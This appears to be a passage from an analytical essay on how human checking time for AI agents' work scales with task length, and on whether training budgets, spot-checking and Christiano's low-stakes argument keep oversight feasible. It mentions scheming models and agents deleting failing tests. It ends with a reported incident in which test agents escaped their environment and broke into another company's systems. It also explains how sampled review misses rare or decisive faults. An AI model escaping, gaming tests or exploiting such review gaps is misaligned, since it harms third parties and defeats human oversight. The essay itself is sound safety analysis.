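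METR's manual reviews suggest that automated tests still leave much of the work of checking code to a human reviewer. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its code changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had missed.

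METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each change that had passed the tests, a third of the time the original work took. This is repair time, not checking time, but it shows how much was left for a reviewer to find.

METR repeated the exercise with people who knew the code better. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. About half of the changes that had passed the tests would not have been accepted. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had in fact adopted. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on this work was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR does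 not interpret this as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback.

### What reviewers miss

The projection depends on how long an adequate check takes, but studies can only record how long reviewers chose to spend. If the reviewers missed serious faults, the recorded time was too short.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the supplied checks caught in two, and had a silent fault that the checks missed in the other two. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Even so, participants handed in 43 of 71 silently faulty programs without fixing them. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at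 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The longer time includes the repair, so the 5-minute difference overstates the extra time spent checking. It is still the best available hint that an adequate check takes considerably longer than a typical one.

More time alone would not have been enough. In 65 of the 71 cases participants did more than run the supplied checks, but in 23 cases the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. One program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero, but the supplied example did not include one. In five other cases participants produced output that revealed a fault but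 did not recognise it.

Skill and practice helped. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and the six beginners fixed 17%. After participants had seen their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. But their vigilance may not have lasted. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between, a result that rests on six people.

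The miss rate would not carry over to professionals reviewing a week's work, because the tasks were short and the researchers had planted the faults. Professionals would know more, but they would also have more material to search. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed 75% of the silent faults in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

Over-trust could explain some of the misses. In Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer who underestimates an agent's error rate stops too early, which looks efficient but lets more faults through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking financial briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may respond differently, but they too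 can be tempted to check less when an agent has a good record.

In training, a missed fault does more harm than a bad product slipping through, because the algorithm reinforces whatever produced it.

### The missing measurement

Estimating b requires timing reviewers on tasks of several lengths while keeping the kind of work and the standard of checking the same. No published study appears to have done this.

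OpenAI and METR have probably collected the data needed to estimate b, which is the slope when the logarithm of review time is plotted against the logarithm of task length. OpenAI's software timed reviews of GDPval tasks that were half an hour to 100 hours long, but the paper's analysis of speed and cost gives only the average review time. METR asked its four maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves, but it published neither. GDPval is a much better candidate because its tasks vary widely in length, whereas the human-written changes in METR's sample averaged only 17 lines.

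The closest published result is in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), where people supervised an agent through tasks of 8 to 16 steps. When they confirmed the work at intermediate points instead of once at the end, the average confirmation took 38% less time, because they had to consider only the latest steps. If each confirmation covered half as many steps, checking time would scale with the number of steps raised to an exponent of about 0.7. If it covered a third as many, the exponent would be about 0.4. These tasks took about four minutes, so they are weak evidence about work that takes weeks.

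Comparing different studies also does not show whether checking time grows faster or slower than task length. Grading took 109 minutes for a 6.7-hour task in GDPval and 20 hours for an attempt in PaperBench. On log-log axes, the line between these points has a slope of 1.2 if the PaperBench task is 48 hours long, but 0.7 if a full replication takes 200 hours. The graders also worked to different standards, which could account for the whole difference in grading time.

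The uncertainty matters more as tasks get longer. The table starts from GDPval's measured review time and gives the hours needed to check one run at three longer task lengths.

| Checking exponent | 40-hour task | Work month (167 hours) | Work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| b = 0.5 | 4.4 | 9 | 31 |
| b = 1 | 11 | 45 | 540 |
| b = 1.2 | 15 | 86 | 1,700 |

The checking ratio from GDPval is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5. Raising b, the exponent on task length, from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the time needed to check a month of work by five and a year of work by 17.

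### Theories of how checking grows

Without measurements, we have to estimate the exponent by argument. The most explicit case for b = 1 is the model in Liang (2026), *The Novelty Bottleneck*. Liang treats a task as a series of small decisions. Some are novel, meaning that the agent cannot predict what the person wants. People have to specify the novel decisions, inspect a share of the output, correct errors and divide up the work. The effort for each of these jobs grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the total effort does too. A better agent reduces the effort per decision but leaves the exponent at 1.

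Liang acknowledges that this conclusion is built into the model's assumptions. The paper's simulations follow the same rules, so they necessarily produce exponents close to 1, between 0.999 and 1.004. The paper is more useful for its explanation of when the model would fail. Checking effort need not grow at all if tests or formal proofs can establish that the work is correct. It can grow more slowly than the task if one high-level decision settles many smaller ones, or if the agent learns what the person wants during the task. Liang considers this last possibility the most likely way for the model to be wrong.

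The model's assumption that a reviewer inspects a fixed share of the output is a weak point for this projection. Reviewers may well inspect a smaller share of long work, which would lower b, though they might then miss more. The model is also based on the number of decisions rather than hours, so it implies b = 1 only if long tasks contain as many decisions per hour as short ones.

In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating work, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall. Slow feedback also limits it, since it can take months to learn whether some results were right. The paper also expects the supply of reviewers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing it, and companies that automate junior jobs stop training their future experts.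 In terms of the power law, C1 would stay roughly constant or even rise while agents improve. The argument is theoretical and gives no rate, but it is a reason not to assume that reviewers will get faster on their own.

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, doubt that the length of an output can predict checking time at all. A short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. They say checking time depends on the novelty of the work, the available evidence, the reviewer's expertise and the stakes, and note that a novice may need days to check a claim an expert can judge in minutes. The power law describes only average checking time, so it allows for the wide variation in these examples. The examples do not show that the average stays flat as tasks get longer. Celik and Al-Hashimi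 themselves expect checking to become harder as claims depend on more earlier claims, and long tasks usually create more of these dependencies.

Lijo's model makes it possible to connect several of these factors to task length. Suppose the time needed to find a fault averages κ minutes if there is one, and the chance of still having missed it falls exponentially as the reviewer keeps looking. Let q be the chance that the work is faulty, R the minutes needed to repair a fault, and c the minutes lost later if nobody finds it. The checking time that minimises the expected total is

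κ × ln(q × (c − R) / κ)

as long as this is positive. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600. A reviewer should then spend about 20 minutes if half of all runs are faulty and about 9 if 5% are. Better agents therefore need less checking on a task of a given length.

That saving disappears for tasks at the agent's 50% time horizon. The agent fails half of these tasks by definition, so q stays at one half as the horizon grows, and checking time depends on how κ, R and c grow with task length. If all three grow in proportion to task length, the logarithm stays the same and b is 1. If a fault in a month of work is as quick to find as a fault in an hour of work, checking time grows only with the logarithm of the loss from a missed fault, and b is close to 0. Most long tasks probably fall in between, because reviewers can skip familiar parts but have more material to search. For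 projecting the crossover, it is sensible to assume that b is between 0.5 and 1, and probably nearer 1 for work whose parts depend heavily on one another. No measurement yet rules out a value below 0.5 or above 1.

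## Evaluation budgets and the calculation of the crossover date

Whether a developer can afford to spend five hours checking a run depends on how many runs it has to check and what an hour of expert time costs. Published datasets and job advertisements give a fair idea of both for short tasks. Nobody knows how many judgements a developer would need to train an agent on week-long tasks, and the crossover date depends heavily on that number.

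### What human judgements have cost

Reward models have usually learned from tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the sources of one training mixture. HH-RLHF-Helpful, in which people compared a chatbot's answers, supplied 115,396 examples. HelpSteer, in which people rated answers on qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, supplied 37,131. The largest source, UltraFeedback, supplied 340,025 examples labeled by GPT-4.

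*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 100,000 to 500,000 pairs as the usual size of a finished dataset. Three people compare each pair, at $2 to $5 per comparison. If that price covers one person's verdict, the dataset costs between $600,000 and $7.5 million.

These judgements are cheap because they are quick. Fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, spending 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, a total of roughly 100,000. The project also found that careful selection can make up for having less data. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the full collection, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

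If experts need one hour to check every seven hours of work, checking 100,000 runs of 40-hour tasks would take them about 570,000 hours.

Advertised pay for those hours varies widely. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) listed a median of $60 an hour for coding and software evaluation, with most jobs paying between $35 and $140. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows platforms offering US residents $24 to $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys.

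Actual pay is closer to the middle of these ranges. Mercor, a marketplace that supplies experts to AI companies, reports an average contracted rate of $90 an hour and payouts of more than $4 million a day. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the company's figures were $86 and about $2 million. Nearly all the growth in payouts came from extra hours, which rose from about 23,000 a day to 44,000. At $90 an hour, the 570,000 hours in the example above would cost $51 million before the marketplace's margin.

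People judge far fewer runs than training generates. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, a blog post by Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, assumes that a developer uses each task five times, with 64 attempts each time, for a total of 320 runs. Mechanize expects each run to use about half a million tokens and cost $7.50. An hour of an expert's time at Mercor's average rate would cost 12 times as much, so developers have a strong incentive to automate the scoring. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry and found that graders are typically automated.

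### Greenblatt's thousand careful labels

In 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sketched how people might supervise AI on long tasks without any special technique. Greenblatt thought it plausible that a model already given a lot of RLHF on short contexts would need only about 1,000 labels on long ones. A developer with $2 million could then spend $2,000 on each label, enough for about 10 hours from an experienced software engineer at $200 an hour. Now $2,000 buys 22 hours at Mercor's average rate, or 33 at the median advertised rate for coding work, but only five hours from an attorney who charges $400 an hour.

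Greenblatt also considered a more expensive version, in which 100 skilled employees spend five days on each label and finish 1,000 labels in 50 days. At eight hours a day and $200 an hour, each label would take 40 hours and the whole set would cost $8 million. The delay may be a bigger problem than the cost, because 50 working days is ten weeks, and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by more than half in that time. Greenblatt noted that a developer could shorten the delay by training on the labels as they arrive.

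A thousand careful judgements might be enough if they are only needed to correct quick ones. Greenblatt suggested training a reward model with two outputs. One predicts the quick, unreliable judgement and is trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. The other predicts how much a careful judgement would differ from the quick one, and is trained on the 1,000 runs that have both. Adding the two outputs gives an estimate of the careful judgement for any run. This should work well if quick judgements go wrong in regular ways, for example by favouring polished reports, but badly if the errors differ from task to task, because 1,000 examples could not cover them.

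Greenblatt doubted that anyone had started labelling with this much effort. He guessed that developers were relying on generalisation from short contexts, because having people read long ones from scratch would cost too much. He would have preferred to avoid this, since it could cause serious problems with a scheming model, one that behaves well in training to pursue other goals later. He was also surprised that so few experiments had measured how many labels RLHF needs in a new domain.

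### Whether training on short tasks carries over

Alibaba's Qwen models provide the most direct support for Greenblatt's assumption. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes a long-document model whose reinforcement learning used only short instructions, because training on long contexts was expensive and few reward models could score long-context tasks. The training still brought the model's behaviour on those tasks closer to human preferences.

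The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) has a similar result for models with a much larger context window. Preference training on samples of at most 8,192 tokens raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on long-context tasks from 7.32 to 8.08 and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 8.56 to 8.76. But answering a question about a long document differs from the long tasks considered here, because a model can do it in one step that doesn't depend on its own earlier decisions.

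In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested longer tasks directly. They trained three small models on tasks that combined several services, such as booking a restaurant to suit a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. The training tasks needed at most 14 tool calls, while the two sets of test tasks needed 16 to 18 and 24 to 28. As training progressed, the two larger models passed a growing share of the checks on both test sets, but the smallest got worse on the longer set late in training. Twenty-eight calls is only twice the training maximum, and agents' horizon doubles in under four months at the newly reported rate. Yu and colleagues also warn that their results, which measure the share of checks passed, do not establish reliable completion of much longer workflows.

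Models seem to generalize less well across larger gaps in difficulty. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on how thousands of models had answered them. They trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less at more distant ones, where some models did worse than they had without it. On one set of exam questions, training on the easiest level helped with other easy questions, but the benefit fell quickly in the harder half.

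Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers, may have worsened Kordi and colleagues' results. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small planning problems improved performance on larger ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and a reinforcement learning method helped most. Kordi and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Sun and colleagues that reward models can generalise to harder problems even when models fine-tuned on easy data do not. That is encouraging for Greenblatt's proposal, which relies on the reward model to generalise.

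Reinforcement learning does not guarantee success, however. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compares models trained at five levels of difficulty and finds that those trained on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones. The mix of training problems could explain some of the disagreement between results. In the experiments in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), models learned to solve problems more complex than any they had trained on, as long as the training set included simple examples. Training only on the hardest problems failed, as did training only on very simple ones. Variety of subject matter probably matters too, because *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reports that training on the short version of one task carries over unevenly to other tasks.

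I would not stretch these results very far.

Given these results, it is reasonable to expect training to carry over to tasks a few times longer if the training tasks cover a range of lengths, but there is little reason to expect it to carry over from ten-minute tasks to month-long ones. Difficulty for a model also differs from length for a person, since Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between their difficulty levels and most human measures. Apart from the Qwen work, the experiments mostly used problems with checkable answers, so they show whether skill carries over, not whether a reward model's standard of good work does. None of them tested Greenblatt's proposal to add a small number of careful long labels to many short ones. The figure of 1,000 is still a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

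### The formula

The calculation combines the growth of the time horizon with the growth of checking time. If the horizon is H0 hours today and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t / D)

Let C0 be the time a person needs today to check a run at the horizon. With checking exponent b, that time grows to

C(t) = C0 × 2^(b × t / D)

On the other side is the time a developer can afford. It is convenient here to measure the budget B in money, so that with N runs to judge and an hourly wage of w, each run can get

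K = B / (N × w)

hours. The crossover comes when C(t) reaches K. Solving for t gives the number of months until then:

t* = (D / b) × log₂(K / C0)

The logarithm is the number of times checking time can still double before it reaches the allowance, and each doubling takes D / b months. If K is smaller than C0, the result is negative and the crossover has already happened.

Multiplying the budget by m delays the crossover by (D / b) × log₂(m) months. Because the delay grows logarithmically, large changes in spending move the date by modest amounts. With D at 3.6 months and b at 1, doubling the budget delays the crossover by 3.6 months, and a tenfold increase delays it by 12. Judging a tenth as many runs, or hiring reviewers at a tenth of the wage, has the same effect as a tenfold increase in the budget.

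### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not a forecast. The horizon is 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months. Checking takes one hour for every seven hours of work, at any task length. As in Greenblatt's sketch, the developer has a budget of $2 million for 1,000 runs and pays a wage of $200 an hour, so K is 10 hours.

Checking a 40-hour task takes 40 / 7, or 5.7 hours. The allowance of 10 hours is 1.75 times as much, which leaves 0.81 doublings:

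t* = 3.6 × log₂(10 / 5.7) = 2.9 months

The longest task that reviewers can check in 10 hours is 70 hours long, and the horizon reaches that length in February 2027. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Longest task reviewers can check | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 70 hours | February 2027 |
| Ten times the budget | 700 hours | February 2028 |
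| Ten times as many runs | 7 hours | Passed around the start of 2026 |
| Checking exponent of 0.5 | 700 hours | February 2028 |
| Horizon doubles every 7 months | 70 hours | May 2027 |
| Checking ratio of 0.27 | 37 hours | Already passed |
| Tasks at the 80% horizon | 70 hours | September to November 2027 |

The result for an exponent of 0.5 depends on the length of the tasks used to measure checking time. GDPval's ratio of one hour of checking per seven hours of work comes from tasks of about seven hours. If checking time grows with the square root of task length from that point, a 40-hour task takes only 2.4 hours to check today, and the crossover is 15 months away. If a developer instead timed its reviewers on 40-hour tasks and found that checking took 5.7 hours, the same exponent would delay the crossover only from 2.9 months to 5.8. Most of the delay that the table shows for a low exponent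 therefore comes from a lower estimate of today's checking time.

GDPval's figure for first reviews is a checking ratio of 0.27. At that ratio, a 40-hour task takes almost 11 hours to check, so the developer in the example is already over budget. The base example is therefore optimistic for a developer training on many different tasks.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of the tasks themselves. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, and Greenblatt allows only $2,000 for a label. If each task costs $1,000 and a reviewer judges one run of it, the remaining $1,000 buys five hours of checking, less than the 5.7 hours needed today. A developer can spread the cost of a task by judging several runs of it.

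Good tasks are also becoming harder to write. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that a linguistics expert could come up with three or four problems a week that OpenAI's o3 failed, but found this harder with GPT-5.

On the other hand, $2 million is a tiny budget for a leading developer. It pays for 10,000 hours, less than a quarter of the hours Mercor's experts work in a day. Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments, the simulated workplaces in which agents practise. If a developer spent $1 billion on human judgements instead and still needed only 1,000 of them, evaluators could spend 5,000 hours on each run and the crossover would be almost three years away. If it needed 100,000 judgements, the size of an ordinary preference dataset, they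 could spend 50 hours on each run and the crossover would come in 11 months. The disagreement over how well training carries over to longer tasks therefore changes the projected crossover date by about two years.

### When the budget grows too

Budgets for expert work are not standing still. If the number of hours a developer can afford per run doubles every g months, the crossover comes when

t* = log₂(K / C0) / (b / D − 1 / g)

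where K is now the allowance at the start. The denominator is the rate at which checking time outgrows the budget, in doublings per month. If g is less than or equal to D / b, the budget grows at least as fast as checking time, and a developer that can afford the checks today never reaches a crossover. One that starts out over budget would catch up eventually if g is strictly less than D / b.

Estimates of g vary widely. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and training environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, a doubling every 20 months. Spending at the marketplaces has grown much faster. According to *Mercor*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026, a doubling about every five months. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake,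 Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that annualised revenue from AI training at Handshake, a competitor, rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

The next table applies both rates to the worked example.

| Budget growth | b = 1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 months | 15 months |
| Doubles every 20 months | 3.5 months | 23 months |
| Doubles every 5 months | 10 months | No crossover |

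Growth at OpenAI's planned rate makes little difference if b is 1. Growth at Mercor's rate would remove the crossover if b is 0.5, but that rate seems unlikely to last. Two more years of doubling every five months would take Mercor's annualised revenue to about $84 billion, while Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's entire spending on research computing in 2026. Mercor's growth has already slowed. Sacra estimates that its revenue was $2 billion in June, which implies a doubling time of seven to nine months since June.

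Marketplace revenue also overstates the checking budget, because experts spend much of their time writing tasks and grading instructions, and Mercor may have taken business from competitors. Rising pay would reduce the hours a given budget buys, and ForkLog expected rates for top experts to reach $150 to $250 an hour within eighteen months. A doubling time between 5 and 20 months seems likely for the next year or so, which puts the crossover in the base example between 3.5 and 10 months away.

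### Whether training tasks sit at the horizon

So far the calculation has assumed that developers train agents on tasks at the 50% horizon. Training near that horizon helps because common reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same task, and if all succeed or all fail, the comparison gives no information about what works. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the agent passes it about 70% of the time.

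That range of pass rates corresponds to a wide range of task lengths. If the curve that METR's formula gives for GPT-5 keeps its shape at a 40-hour horizon, an agent would pass 70% of tasks that take people 14 hours and 2.5% of tasks that take 3,600 hours. Under the alternative curve with a falling failure rate, the pass rate would fall to 2.5% at about 500 hours. Developers can choose hard tasks instead of long ones, because many short tasks will also have low pass rates.

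Most training tasks appear to be well below the horizon, judging by their prices. At $90 an hour, $200 to $2,000 pays for 2 to 22 hours of expert time, including the time needed to write the task and build the grader. Paying someone to complete a month-long task once, to confirm that it is possible, would alone cost $15,000. Barber and Denain's interviewees had heard of tasks priced at $20,000 but called them rare. A developer can avoid some of these costs by taking tasks from existing projects where the work has already been done.

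If training tasks are a fixed fraction r of the horizon, the crossover comes D × log₂(1 / r) months later, whatever the value of b. Tasks a quarter as long as the horizon delay the crossover by two doubling times, or 7.2 months in the example. The crossover in the row for the 80% horizon is later for the same reason, since that horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

A developer could also stop increasing the length of the tasks that people judge. It would never exceed its budget, but it would rely more and more on generalisation. Suppose people judge no task longer than 70 hours. At the newly reported rate, agents would be attempting 700-hour tasks one year after the crossover and 7,000-hour tasks after two. Yu and colleagues saw improvement on tasks twice as long as those in training, but nothing in the evidence suggests that generalisation would extend to tasks a hundred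 times as long. The crossover is better understood as the date when agents' tasks start to outgrow the tasks people judge than as the date when training stops working.

### A model of agents in paid work

A model of agent economics published on the EA Forum in February 2026 also treats human checking as the main constraint, but for agents doing paid work. Its author compared the cost of hiring a person with the cost of running an agent until it succeeds, with a human reviewing every attempt:

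review cost per success = review share × task length × hourly wage / chance of success

The review share is the same quantity as the checking ratio. The model keeps it at 20% for tasks of every length, which means b is 1. At a wage of $150 an hour, review costs $30 per hour of task length. The author assumed that an agent takes 80 steps per hour of human work at $0.22 each, so running it costs $17.60. Review is therefore 63% of the total cost.

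The upper end of the post's 45% to 70% range for plausible inputs is too low. At $0.10 a step, the post gives human review a 52% share, but its own formula gives 79%. The share that goes to people must rise as computing gets cheaper.

The model also implies a minimum horizon for each task length. Review alone costs as much as hiring a person when the review share equals the agent's chance of success. An agent whose work needs 20% review must therefore succeed more than 20% of the time to be cheaper than a person, even if running it is free. Using the curve with a falling failure rate, the author calculated that this requires a horizon of at least 12 hours for a 40-hour task and 48 hours for a 160-hour task. For the 160-hour task, the minimum is 29 hours with 10% review and 73 hours with 30% review.

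The model's dates are too late according to METR's newer results. The model started from a 5-hour horizon and a seven-month doubling time, which would have produced a 40-hour horizon in November 2027. If the figure of about a work week is right, agents reached that horizon a year earlier. The author expected agents to have even odds of completing a 160-hour task by January 2029, and the newly reported rate would bring that forward to mid-2027. The formulas for review cost and the minimum horizon do not depend on these dates.

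The outlook for human review is much better in the model than in the worked example, although both assume that checking time grows in proportion to task length. This is because clients pay for finished work. A client who would pay a person for 160 hours of work can afford 32 hours of review if the agent succeeds often enough, and a task twice as long justifies twice as much review. In training, a developer usually discards the work and keeps only the reviewer's verdict, and a verdict on a month-long task is not necessarily worth more to the developer than one on a day-long task. A company could therefore review every month-long job its agents do for clients and still be unable to afford the same reviews in training.

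## Checking only a sample of the runs

A developer that cannot afford to check every run it has selected can check some of them and leave the rest unread. If people check a share p of the N runs, the same budget allows K / p hours for each check instead of K, and the crossover formula gives a delay of

(D / b) × log₂(1 / p)

months. With D at 3.6 months and b at 1, checking 10% of the runs delays the crossover by 12 months and checking 1% delays it by 24. At b = 0.5 the delays double.

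Each tenfold cut in the spot-checking rate delays the crossover by a year, as long as the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In the worked example, the developer had 10,000 expert hours for 1,000 runs. Cutting the sample to 100 runs moves the crossover from February 2027 to February 2028, and cutting it to 10 moves it to February 2029. Checking a single run, which reviewers could study for all 10,000 hours, moves it to February 2030, and the sample can't be cut any further. A developer with a fixed budget would have to check a tenth as many runs each year to keep delaying the crossover.

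### What a small sample misses

Suppose an agent commits a certain fault, such as deleting a test that its code fails, in a share r of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n randomly chosen runs include at least one with the fault is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If one run in 1,000 is faulty, checking 100 runs finds a faulty one about 10% of the time, checking 1,000 about 63% and checking 3,000 about 95%. These chances hardly depend on how many runs the agent made. Checking 3,000 runs is about as likely to find a faulty one among ten million as among a hundred thousand, although the ten million contain a hundred times as many faulty runs.

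An agent can have a fault rate above zero even if a sample of its runs contains no faults. If all n runs checked are clean, the highest fault rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the r that solves (1 − r)^n = 0.05. When n is above about 30, r is close to 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean checks, the agent could still be committing the fault in 3% of its runs, or 30,000 in a million. The table adds these figures to the worked example.

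| Runs checked | Hours per check | Crossover | Chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 fault | Highest fault rate after clean checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | February 2027 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 100 | February 2028 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,000 | February 2029 | 1% | 26% |
| 1 | 10,000 | February 2030 | 0.1% | 95% |

Large companies, at least, will still be able to afford to look for faults of this frequency. At the worked example's checking ratio and wage, 3,000 checks cost $3.4 million on 40-hour tasks, $14 million on month-long tasks and $171 million on year-long ones. The cost also rises in proportion to the fault's rarity, so finding a fault that occurs in one run in 100,000 with the same confidence would cost about $340 million, even on 40-hour tasks.

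The formula also assumes that a reviewer always recognises the fault. If reviewers catch only a share s of the faults in the runs they check, r × s replaces r. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 39% of silent faults. If reviewers caught the same share, 1,000 checks would find the 1-in-1,000 fault only a third of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would take about 7,600 checks. Careful professionals should do better, but a developer that rushes each check to fit in more of them may lose more through a lower s than it gains through a higher n.

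### Sampling steps within a run

Reviewers could instead read a random 10% of the steps in every run. This works well for catching faults that an agent repeats. If an agent skips a required test at 20 points in a run, the sample will include at least one of those points 88% of the time. But if the fault is a single decisive step, the sample will include it only 10% of the time.

Wang and colleagues count 201 events in the log of the run in which an agent renamed its account "Alex Turner". Only two of them, the renaming and the message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. A random sample of 20 events would include at least one of the two 19% of the time. Most of the agent's actions in such a sample would be harmless-looking reports that it was still waiting for a reply.

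A step may also look reasonable until the reviewer has seen another one. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the trajectory contradicted the agent's error before the run failed, often an observation that the agent had received but never mentioned. If a reviewer needs to see both the mistaken step and the observation that contradicts it, a 10% sample of steps will include both only about 1% of the time. Agents go on using their errors, so later steps also contain traces of them. The median error passed through five recorded stages before the visible failure, and a 10% sample would include at least one of the five 41% of the time. The reviewer would still have to recognise the error without the context that exposed it. These counts are approximate because they come from an AI annotator, and nobody has measured how well it agrees with human annotators.

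Sampling a tenth of the steps also cuts review time by much less than 90%, because a reviewer has to learn the task before judging any part of the work. If the extra time GDPval's first reviews take, compared with its average ones, is spent learning the task, reading only a tenth of the work would shorten a 109-minute first review to about 55 minutes. At b = 1, that delays the crossover by about 3.6 months, compared with 12 under the simple formula. For a developer that wants verdicts on complete work, checking fewer runs and reading each one in full is usually better.

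### When average behaviour is enough

Training can tolerate many missed faults as long as it keeps correcting the agent's usual behaviour. *Low stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, sets out the conditions. A situation is low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. The developer can then train on decisions as they arise. When circumstances change, the model may behave badly for a while, but retraining on new judgements corrects it before the losses add up to much.

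Christiano states the goal as a limit on how far the total value of the model's decisions may fall below that of an aligned model. The shortfall should grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most harm that one decision can do, k is the delay, counted in decisions, before training on a decision affects the model's behaviour, and T is the number of decisions so far. If T quadruples, the permitted total doubles, so the average shortfall per decision halves. There is a proof for simple models whose training has a single best solution that the algorithm can approach steadily. For neural networks, Christiano offers only a heuristic argument that something similar should hold.

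The argument assumes a perfect objective, which Christiano acknowledges nobody can compute because some consequences take years to appear. But it does not require a person to judge every decision. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes the ideal as continuous training on a random subset of the cases the system actually meets, with people labelling a small fraction when labelling everything is impractical. *Human in the counterfactual loop* proposes the same arrangement as a form of supervision, with a person taking part in each decision with a small probability because human time is expensive and human responses are slow. Checking fewer cases slows learning. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements, so a developer that checks 1% of cases should expect errors about ten times as large as if it checked them all.

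Longer tasks weaken the low-stakes assumption. A month-long run can do more harm than a ten-minute one, which raises ρ. The run and its review also take longer, which raises k. Christiano's bound is useful only while ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake.

The assumption fails for irreversible acts, because later training cannot undo them. Christiano explicitly excludes such acts by requiring that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. Sampling also does not protect against faults that appear only in circumstances missing from the sample. The rule of three bounds the fault rate only for the kind of runs that people checked.

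An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved both problems. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, recounts how agents taking a hacking test escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for solutions. About 700 agents joined the attack, and OpenAI recognised them as its own only after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI blamed a rare combination of circumstances, including tasks that seemed impossible and agents that could exchange messages. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. A random sample of runs in which agents worked alone on solvable tasks could have contained no misbehaviour, however large the sample was.

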